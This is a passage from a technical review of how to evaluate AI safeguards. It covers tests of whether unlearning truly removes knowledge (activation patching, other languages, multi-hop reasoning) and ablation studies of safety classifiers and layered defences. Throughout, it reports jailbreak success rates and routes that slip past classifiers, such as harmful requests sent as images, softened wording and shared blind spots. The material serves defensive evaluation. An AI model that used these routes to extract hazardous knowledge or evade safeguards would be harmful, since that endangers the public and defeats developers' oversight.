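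The restored coefficients, however, come from the original model, which computes the answer before its last layers. A high recovery therefore shows that the unlearned model's final layers can still output the answer when given the right coefficients, but not that the rest of the unlearned model could produce them.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, projected a model's parameters onto its vocabulary to find *concept vectors*, each of which encodes one concrete concept, and built a benchmark of hundreds of them in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less susceptible to adversarial attempts to recover it. This shows that the model's knowledge of these concepts depended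 on the vectors, which restoring the value vectors could not show.

#### Lookup and extraction

Knowledge that stays in the weights may be reachable through one question format but not another. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages in how a model recalls a fact. In the *lookup* stage, MLPs add information about a subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the residual stream. In the *extraction* stage, later components pick out the information the question asks for and turn it into an answer.

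For one of their two datasets, the researchers used path patching to locate the stages. They first looked for components with a direct effect on the answer, which they assigned to extraction, and then for the MLPs with the most effect through those components. They changed selected facts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, either in the lookup MLPs or in components chosen by their effect on the output. Changes to the lookup MLPs held up better than changes to the other components when the researchers asked for the same facts in multiple-choice form.

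Different prompt formats may share the same lookup but can use different extraction components. If unlearning changes only the extraction components for one format, the fact stays in the residual stream, where those for another format can use it. The usual importance scores may make this more likely because they rank components by their effect on the output for one format, which favours that format's extraction stage.

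### The Unlearning Depth Score

The experiments with RMU and with component restoration each depended on a particular idea of how the unlearning method worked. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) proposed the Unlearning Depth Score, which applies to any unlearning method. The score is 0 if a fact is intact inside the model and 1 if it is as absent as it would be from a model that had never seen it.

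The calculation needs three models. The *full model* learned everything, including the facts in question. The *retain model* had the same training without those facts. The *unlearned model* is the full model after unlearning.

In stage 1, the researchers run the full model on a question and its correct answer. At one layer, they replace the full model's residual stream with the retain model's at the positions where the full model predicts the answer. The drop in the answer's log probability, Δ₁, measures how much information about the answer the full model has at that layer that the retain model lacks. Using the retain model's activations preserves what both models learned, whereas replacing them with zeros would remove it.

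In stage 2, they repeat this with the unlearned model's residual stream and call the fall Δ₂. If the full model can still read the answer from the unlearned model's activations, Δ₂ is near zero. If the unlearned model is as ignorant as the retain model, Δ₂ equals Δ₁. The score for one fact is

score = Σ Δ₁ × clip(Δ₂/Δ₁) / Σ Δ₁

where the sums run over all layers with a Δ₁ above 0.05, and "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. For example, if two layers have a Δ₁ of 0.5 and 1.5 and a Δ₂ of 0.4 and 0.3, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2. The score is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, which is closer to the ratio of the layer that held more of the fact.

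#### What the tests of the score establish

Lee and colleagues compared the score with 19 other measures on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They used 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, produced by eight unlearning methods. The score had the highest *faithfulness*, at 0.971. This means that, given a random model that learned the facts and a random model that didn't, the score ranks the two correctly 97.1% of the time. The best measure that used only the models' outputs reached 0.947.

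The faithfulness figure comes from 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that had not, rather than from the 150 unlearned models, because nobody knows how much an unlearned model really retains. Researchers used the 150 models to test whether the score stays stable when a model is compressed or briefly retrained, and the score did better on this than any other measure. Its accuracy on suppressed knowledge therefore remains an inference, though a reasonable one. In a further check, models that had never seen half of the facts scored between 0.455 and 0.496, depending on their size.

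One case also shows why the researchers pass the activations back through a working model. They looked at a model trained to prefer "I don't know" and similar answers, using a question whose answer was "historical fiction". A simpler technique, which reads each layer directly through the model's final output step, gave an erasure score of 0.801, while the Unlearning Depth Score was 0.209. Unlearning had probably changed how the middle layers represented the fact, so the output step could no longer read it there, but the later layers of the full model could.

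#### Variation between prompt types

In another model that had learned to reply "I don't know", the average score was 0.076 over 361 questions. It was 0.624 for the 21 yes-or-no questions and between 0.025 and 0.049 for person names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of "yes" and so changes the model more deeply, but is unrelated in meaning to a book title. An evaluator who tested this model only with yes-or-no questions would have greatly overestimated how deep the unlearning went.

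#### The retain model

A retain model is easy to make for invented authors, because the researchers only have to leave some biographies out of a short round of training. If a model learned hazardous biology from the web, the developer would have to filter the original training data and train a second model from scratch, which would take as much compute as the first. Someone would also have to decide which of millions of documents count as a source of the knowledge.

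Without a retain model, an evaluator can run stage 2 alone and average Δ₂ over all layers. This ranked the 150 models almost the same way as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). The average can show which of two methods unlearned a fact more deeply, but not whether either went deep enough, because judging coverage requires a reference value for a model that never learned the fact, and this scale has none.

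The score also measures something narrower than harm. It covers short answers inside a longer text, not procedures with many steps. A low score means that the full model can recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations. An evaluator has to test separately, from outside the model, whether a user could get the unlearned model to state that fact.

### The same facts in another language

Most tests of outside routes use invented people or facts from an encyclopedia, because the researcher then knows exactly what the model should have forgotten. That is harder to specify for hazardous knowledge, so these experiments are better evidence that gaps occur than of how large the gaps would be for biology or cybersecurity.

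In October 2026, Lizzo and Heck reported what happens when a model unlearns facts in one language and is then questioned about them in another. They used translations of the TOFU questions, and bilingual reviewers accepted at least 93% of a sample in every language. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. By the benchmark's criterion, unlearning succeeds if the p-value is above 0.1.

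| Language of unlearning | Tested in English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

The model passed every type of test in the language used for unlearning. After unlearning in English, it also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari. The two Hindi tests used the same words, so the script alone changed the result. Unlearning in Hindi did not carry over to any of the European languages.

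Failing this criterion doesn't prove that the model remembers the facts, because the test detects any difference from the model that never learned them, including damage. In a comparison of methods by the same researchers, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target answers less likely, reduced Llama 3's score for general usefulness to zero. The resulting model failed the criterion by a very large margin. After unlearning in English, usefulness in Hindi had fallen from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage could explain part of the failure there. A p-value above 0.1 also doesn't prove that two models are the same, and the difference between p-values of 0.090 and 0.112 would mean little.

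An intervention provides better evidence that language affects what the model can still recall. The researchers separated the weights involved in recalling the facts into a part shared across languages and a smaller remainder for each language. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all languages, while removing a remainder mainly affected its own language. These results come from a single unlearning method, which the researchers developed themselves.

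In *Knowledge Beyond Language* (May 2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues avoid the problem with p-values by counting correct answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then unlearned some of the facts in all eight. Their Knowledge Persistence Score takes the facts the model no longer answers correctly in one language and gives the share it still answers correctly in another.

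| Share of facts to forget | Persistence in the other training languages | Persistence in two languages not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

These are averages for one method, negative preference optimisation, which treats the answers to forget as examples of bad answers. In the worst cases, Hebrew and Tamil, an average of 44% of the facts that seemed forgotten were still available in another training language, even though the researchers had applied unlearning in all those languages. Some facts were also still available in Afrikaans and Spanish, in which the model had never been trained on them.

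Facts that the model failed to give in English were the least likely to survive in the other training languages, with a persistence of 0.07 to 0.17. The score may exaggerate the contrast with Tamil or Hebrew because it counts every wrong answer after unlearning as forgotten, including answers that the model would have got wrong before. An evaluator could correct this by keeping only the facts that the original model answered correctly in both languages.

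### Reaching a fact through reasoning

A question may also require a deleted fact only as one step towards its answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of such multi-hop questions. Suppose a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. A chain question might ask on which continent he held citizenship, which the model can answer only by combining the deleted fact with the location of France. Other questions refer to a person by another name, or require the model to apply a general rule, combine several conditions, eliminate alternatives, or reason back from a false consequence.

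The benchmark covers these six structures, six unlearning methods and three models. *Forget quality* is the relative loss of accuracy:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

The table gives it in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four of the seven question types.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | False consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
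| Negative preference optimisation | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

The task-vector method, which subtracts the weight change that came with learning the facts, does about equally well on direct and chain questions. An evaluator who used only those two types would miss that it removes less than half as much when the question works back from a false consequence. The weak routes also vary with the method and the model. Elimination questions are among the hardest to block for the first three methods in the table and the easiest or nearly the easiest for the other three. In Llama, RMU had its highest forget quality (87.9%) on questions that combine conditions, but in Qwen3-14B it had its lowest (10.8%) on those questions.

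The negative figures are a reason for caution about the measure. A forget quality of −43.9% means that accuracy rose by almost half after unlearning, for instance from 50% to 72%. Unlearning can't have taught the model more about the facts, so it must have changed how the model handles such questions. The measure can also overstate forgetting, because a model that has lost some of its ability to reason will fail multi-hop questions even if it remembers the facts. In one experiment by Qian and colleagues, PALU halved Llama's performance on a general reasoning test. An evaluator can check for this by asking questions with the same structure about facts that the model was supposed to keep.

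#### Working out a deleted fact

A multi-hop question still requires the model to use the deleted fact, but a user can also deduce that fact from others the model has kept. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how often this remains possible. They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew and applied five unlearning methods in several versions. For each fact, they asked the unlearned model about related facts up to three steps away and recorded those it still affirmed with enough confidence. Another language model then judged how well one could infer the deleted fact from this list alone.

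One of the deleted facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer affirmed this confidently, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two facts, which make it plausible but don't prove it. The researchers deliberately count such uncertain inferences because partial evidence can also reveal a fact.

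In most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, measured effectiveness fell by at least 20% once the judge could use related facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. Many of the largest percentage falls were from very low scores. One version of gradient ascent fell by 52%, but only from 0.157 to 0.076 on a scale where 1 is complete success. A more informative case is a version of negative preference optimisation that fell from 0.690 to 0.585 while leaving about 94% of the model's answers on neighbouring facts unchanged. Where effectiveness barely fell, the method had usually destroyed much of the surrounding knowledge as well.

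The judge could have distorted the results by using its own knowledge of the facts. Wei and colleagues read the judge's reasoning in 50 cases and found no sign of this, and its scores correlated strongly with those of three human raters. It was better than people at finding inferences in long lists of facts, but it sometimes missed inferences that took several steps.

#### Deleting the supporting facts

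If a model can still infer a deleted fact from related facts, a developer could delete those related facts too. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each model. They chose the facts with the most supporting paths, where a path is a chain of other facts that together imply the fact to be deleted. For example, the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father together imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

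They compared unlearning the target facts alone, the targets with every supporting fact that a search had found, and the targets with a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of supporting facts that breaks every path found. If all the paths to a target run through Arthur being Ron's father, the cut contains only that fact. The results below are for Gemma and a version of negative preference optimisation that also trains on facts to keep.

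| Facts unlearned | Supporting paths weakened (1 = all broken) | Answers on nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Deleting all the supporting facts closed nearly every path but also removed most of the nearby knowledge. With plain gradient ascent, this gave Gemma a perfect 1.000 for weakened paths, but zero for both nearby facts and a reasoning test. The score for weakened paths is therefore meaningless without the other two. The minimum cut is a better compromise, though it left many paths usable. This tradeoff would be a serious problem when removing dangerous knowledge that follows from ordinary science, because students and doctors need the supporting facts.

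Also, a cut can break only the paths that someone has found. The search found usable paths for 93% of Gemma's targets and 96% of Qwen's. It kept 1,376 paths for Gemma, compared with 2,794 in a reference map built from the books, and 2,618 for Qwen, compared with 3,197. In Qwen, the average score for the minimum cut fell from 0.99 when the researchers unlearned 50 targets to 0.73 when they unlearned 200. They suggest this is partly because the search covered the additional targets less well.

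### A lower bound on what remains

When an evaluator tries several ways of getting an answer from an unlearned model, the best result is a minimum for what the model can still do. In symbols, if T is the set of attempts the evaluator made on a route and s(t) is the score on attempt *t*, then

max s(t) over T ≤ max s(t) over all possible attempts

As with the jailbreak tests described earlier, more attempts can raise the left side but never lower the right side. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about all tests that only vary a model's input, since there are far too many possible inputs to search.

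If removing two directions recovered 71% of the biology score lost under RMU, at least 71% of the loss was reversible and at most 29% was due to erasure. A better intervention might lower that 29% limit. A failed attempt to recover knowledge, such as removing refusal from the RMU variant, rules out one explanation but sets no upper limit on what the model retains.

The bound holds only if the recovered answer comes from knowledge still in the unlearned model. Inserting activations from the original model may supply the answer, as the restored coefficients could have done, and training the model on related material may teach it the answer again. Lucky guesses can also raise the score, as can repairing general damage to the model. Evaluators therefore need controls, such as running the same intervention on a model that never had the knowledge.

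Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and recovered some knowledge from models after each one. Changing a model's activations or weights generally revealed more than changing the prompt. They compare such tests to loading a building with more weight than it will ever carry. They found that the results of some internal interventions could serve as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge unfamiliar prompts would recover. They observed this only in the models and prompts they tested, so a new prompt could still recover more than the estimate.

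## Switching classifiers on and off

Researchers studying the effects of unlearning had to compare the model with a second one or alter its activations. An evaluator can switch off a classifier that runs outside the model without changing the model's weights or activations, so a rise in harmful output can't be a side effect of damage to the model.

An output classifier doesn't affect what the model writes until it blocks something, so the evaluator can use the same answers to compare results with the classifier on and off. The model answers each request once, and the evaluator records what the classifier would have blocked. This removes the chance variation between separate runs. Developers do much the same in a *shadow deployment*, where a classifier labels real traffic without acting on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's newest classifiers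 this way for a month and found that they would have refused 0.05% of queries.

### What a classifier can see

An *input classifier* checks the request before the model answers, so it must assess harm without access to the answer. An *output classifier* checks only the answer, often while the model is still writing it. An *exchange classifier* checks the answer together with the request. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses the term "output classifier" for what is an exchange classifier under these definitions.

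A classifier can't block content it doesn't receive. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to a model, first as text and then as images of the same text. Two text-only classifiers blocked 100 and 81 of the text versions but none of the images. A classifier that also reads images blocked 99 of each. The text-only classifiers blocked no harmless images either, so their failure came from never receiving the images, not from misjudging them.

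The damage depended on the model behind the classifier. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests with no classifier, 59% and 61% with the text-only classifiers, and 2% with the classifier that reads images. Another model gave harmful answers to only 6% of the image requests without a classifier, so the text-only classifiers' inability to read images did little harm there.

### From 86% to under 5%

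The best-known classifier ablation is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. They used the examples to train input and output classifiers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

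The test contained 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts combined published jailbreaks, new ones from internal testing, and changes such as translation. The researchers had kept these techniques out of the classifiers' training data. They also discarded any attempt that failed against a helpful-only model, so a low success rate can't mean that the model didn't know the answers. The same filter helps explain why the success rate without classifiers was so high.

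The result is strong evidence that the classifiers stop most attempts of these kinds on these ten questions. It isn't evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it doesn't show that the classifiers work on each question. If every question had the same number of attempts, one could have a success rate of almost 50% while the other nine had zero. Results can vary widely between questions. When human red-teamers attacked an earlier prototype, four of their reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

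The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, so new attacks could succeed somewhat more often.

An output classifier may block an answer after the model has already written something dangerous, so a block doesn't always prevent harm. In a check of 10,000 outputs, the system blocked 96.7% of attempts, but in 117 cases the text before the block was already harmful. During human testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Evaluators therefore need to score what users receive from the deployed system as well as the classifier's decisions.

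#### Adding one component at a time

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer of protection on a random tenth of the prompts from the human testing.

| System | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Safety-trained model | About 14% |
| Safety-trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Both classifiers together lowered the success rate by 13.5 points in this test, compared with more than 81 points in the automated test. But they stopped a similar share of otherwise successful attempts, about 96% in this test and at least 94% in the automated one. The drop in points was smaller here mostly because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so the answers contained little forbidden information even without safeguards.

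The output classifier's contribution of 1.5 points depends on the order of the tests, as refusal's did in the earlier example with vague wording. The classifier was tested last, when only 2 points were left to remove.

### Blocks and refusals

Most classifiers sit in front of a model that can also refuse. *Jev* is a guardrail that scores prompts for harmfulness, and *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives separate counts for Jev's blocks and the model's refusals.

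| Test set | Harmful prompts | Answered, classifier off | Answered, classifier on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 349 | 2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 200 | 178 | 15 |

With the classifier on, the model answered 2.4% of prompts across both sets combined. Under a 5% limit, the system would pass on the combined figure but fail on XSTest, where the model answered 7.5%.

The classifier blocked 517 AdvBench prompts, but the number of answers fell by only 347. Without the classifier, the model had refused 171 of the AdvBench prompts. If it would refuse the same ones again, at least 168 of the blocked prompts would have been refused anyway. Blocking them prevented no harm in this system, though it would matter if the model's refusals later weakened.

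Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of a protected system's refusals came from the classifier. For one text classifier, the share was zero when the request arrived as an image. For disguised text, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier's share was 41 to 45%. The share rose to 99% when the evaluators gave the classifier the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed classifier could read. An evaluator should therefore give the classifier exactly what the user sent, and also run the same requests with the classifier off on every route.

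#### Catching what the model would refuse

A classifier could have a high detection rate and still miss the requests that matter most. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent the same. In eight tries per prompt, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit at least once. Karne tested seven classifiers, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Four read text, and three were *probes* or similar detectors that read the model's internal activations.

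All seven were better at catching requests the model refused than requests it answered. On the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and only 4% of the answered ones. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 63% and 55% respectively. When results were averaged over the four text classifiers, the gap appeared in all eight harm categories, so differences in topic don't explain it. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.13 for a small mixed group to 1.88 for misinformation.

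An evaluator can avoid overrating such a classifier by first running the model without it, then scoring the classifier only on requests that the model answered. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without the safeguards in OpenAI's interface, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers about biology. The report also covers BioTIER, a separate evaluation that SecureBio used to assess the safeguards after the limited release. The first result shows that the model produced information for the safeguards to block, but subtracting one result from the other wouldn't measure the safeguards' effect because the two evaluations were different.

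### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing of Anthropic's original design found two kinds of route past the separate input and output classifiers, because each classifier processed only part of the exchange. Some answers, such as "Twice a day, with food," could be good or dangerous advice depending on the question, so they can't be judged alone.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, taking the request into account each time. This used about 50% more compute than the pair. To reduce this, they built a two-stage version in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production version uses a probe as the first stage and combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score in the second.

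Paid red-teamers attacked all four systems, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
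| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

These rates measure how often testers found a working strategy, not how much harm remains, because somebody who has found a strategy can use it repeatedly. The definition of a serious failure also excludes attacks that always work but only on one question, or even on five.

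#### How much the counts prove

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half the old design's, but with so few failures the difference could easily be chance. Suppose that both designs fail equally often and that queries are independent. Each of the 15 failures then has a probability of 226/(695 + 226) = 0.245 of belonging to the exchange classifier. The probability that it gets two or fewer is

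Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* failures out of 15. Two equally good designs would therefore produce a result this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. If testers had found no failures at all in its 226,000 queries, the probability would have been about 0.03.

The real uncertainty is greater because queries are not independent. One person may send thousands while developing a single attack, then adapt it into several related ones.

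The three newer systems, which all judge the whole exchange, had 8 failures in 993,000 queries combined. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. This is better evidence for the exchange approach, but the researchers also changed the tests for the two-stage and production systems. They replaced four of the eight questions and paid more for attacks that worked on every question.

Attacks on the exchange classifier also took longer to find. Testers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the old design, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. But a single self-reported time is weak evidence, and serious failures in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find. No attack in the paid programme got all eight answers from that system, though experts outside the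 programme found some that did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found one serious failure in the production system in about 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find.

The guarded models differed as well. Claude Opus 4 may have refused more requests by itself than Claude Sonnet 3.7, or it may have given better answers when an attack succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so it might be better at judging answers even without the request. A cleaner experiment would guard the same model with the same classifier, once with the request visible to the classifier and once with it hidden.

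The case for exchange classifiers therefore rests partly on their design, which gives them the information that the old classifiers lacked on the two missed classes of route. Comparing the success rate for each class before and after the change would test this more directly than comparing the total number of failures.

### When classifiers miss the same cases

Developers often combine classifiers, hoping one will catch what another misses. If two classifiers catch the same cases, removing either may change little, as with the backup components inside a model. The benefit of adding a second classifier depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first.

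Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that see the same inputs. If the first misses a share p₁ of attacks and the second a share p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10%, they jointly miss 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. In the last case, the second classifier adds nothing.

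#### The cost in false alarms

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers on 344 requests that the model refused when bluntly worded but answered when the wording was softer. The best single classifier missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108 when a flag from either classifier was enough, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false-alarm rate, the best single classifier missed 116, so most of the improvement came from flagging more prompts.

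When Karne held the pairs to 1% false alarms, the best pair missed 163 requests, more than the best classifier alone. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent. These shared misses explain only a small part of the disappointing results, although Karne attributes the results to them. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, because each classifier needed a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms down. The shared weakness is easier to see in the single-classifier results, where all seven classifiers flagged fewer requests when the wording was indirect.

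Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone at the same refusal rate. The probe was also nearly as good as the classifier. In Karne's experiment, averaging beat the best single classifier only for the pair made up of the two strongest. Averaging may therefore work best when neither classifier is much weaker than the other.

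#### Correlation without a shared weakness

Two classifiers' misses can be correlated even if the classifiers share no flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded against each. For pairs of safeguards that excluded the strongest one, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. The overlap could therefore come almost entirely from the requests and the attack.

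That experiment used a different prompt against each safeguard, so it shows whether attackers can get the same information past both, but not whether a single prompt gets past both, which the formula requires. An evaluator also has to attack the full system. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, combining the separate results underestimated how often attacks on the full system succeeded. It also underestimated how often the system refused harmless requests, giving an estimate of 60% when the measured rate was 83%.

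Removing a safeguard can also change little because it was never effective against the type of attack being tested. In the main attack, which used fluent sentences, a guard model reduced success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. One of those five, a filter for improbable text, blocked none of the fluent prompts but blocked every prompt with a particular machine-generated suffix. An evaluator who tested only fluent attacks would have concluded that the filter was useless. The guard model's effectiveness also varied, with a second kind of attack succeeding against it in 19% of attempts.

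### Switching off one stage

In a cascade such as Anthropic's two-stage design, switching off the first classifier is ambiguous, because the system could then send every exchange to the second classifier or send none. Sending every exchange may make the system safer and more expensive, while sending none leaves it with no protection.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured how much this choice matters in their own gateway, which screens text for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents. The gateway's early stages forward doubtful inputs to a neural classifier. They switched that classifier off in three ways and counted how many of 25,000 decisions changed.

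| What happens to inputs meant for the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| They continue as if allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as attacks | 12 |

They also left the classifier in place and made it give the same verdict every time. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, and always answering "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse, so no set of verdicts could change more than 152 decisions. Most of the 674 changes in the first test came from sending the inputs down a different path rather than from losing the classifier's judgement. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results, because the gateway's rules would have blocked nearly all of the inputs whatever either classifier decided.

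An evaluator can learn how much a classifier stage could matter on each route by running the route twice, once with the stage fixed to flag everything and once with it fixed to pass everything. When reporting the result of switching a stage off, the evaluator has to say where that stage's inputs went. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences and found that 16 had their components measured by removing or isolating them, but only one came with a full explanation of what happened to the removed stage's inputs.

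## Designing a route-by-route check

To check whether a mechanism covers every listed route, an evaluator has to combine several of the tests described so far, and their order affects how much work is needed. An evaluator who removes parts of the mechanism before checking that the unprotected system can do harm may put most of the effort into routes that need no protection. The procedure below begins with a written claim and ends with a table with one row per route.

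### The claim and the tolerated harm rate

The evaluator first writes down what the mechanism has to achieve. The AI Security Institute suggests rewording usage policies, so that a ban on malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. A testable claim also has to specify an actor, a set of routes and a limit. For example, the claim might be that fewer than 1% of attempts on any listed route yield usable harmful output when the actor is a novice with less than $30,000.

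The limit can be a harm rate per attempt or an amount of effort. A rate is easy to compare with the mechanism on and off, but it does not account for retries. At 1% per independent attempt, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

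The effort needed to break a system is a better measure against determined attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said that the same model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harms. But skilled testers can't repeat five hours of work hundreds of times for every part an evaluator removes. A practical compromise is to measure rates for the ablations and effort for the complete system.

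Either limit should follow from the damage it would allow. Clymer and colleagues start with a tolerated level of expected damage. They then model how much the assistant helps attackers, and use that model to work out whether the safeguards slow attackers down enough to stay within that level. This step has gone wrong if nobody can trace the limit to a level of damage, or if the limit changed after the results came in.

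### The list of routes

Threat-modelling experts then list the routes. Narrow routes reveal more gaps, but each one needs hundreds of trials, and five topics in four languages and three formats give 60 combinations. Clymer and colleagues accept testing a subset that includes requests from every stage on the way to harm. If that subset is still too large, they suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards. They reason that users who fail at these tasks will probably fail at the rest, an assumption that needs its own evidence.

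A route is too broad if its prompts behave like two different groups, for instance if no direct question succeeds but 60% of requests for code do. The evaluator should split such a route and test both halves with fresh prompts. Success can also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat refusal. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewording. The evaluator should therefore test each route with many wordings instead of repeating one prompt hundreds of times.

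### The intact system

The evaluator next measures the harm rate on each route with every safeguard on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, recommends testing both the model alone and the complete system that users will meet. Results for the model alone make failures easier to explain, but a claim about coverage in use depends on results for the complete system. A suspiciously low harm rate may come from timeouts and empty replies that the scoring software counted as safe.

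#### How many trials

If a route's true harm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful output in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result is therefore

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

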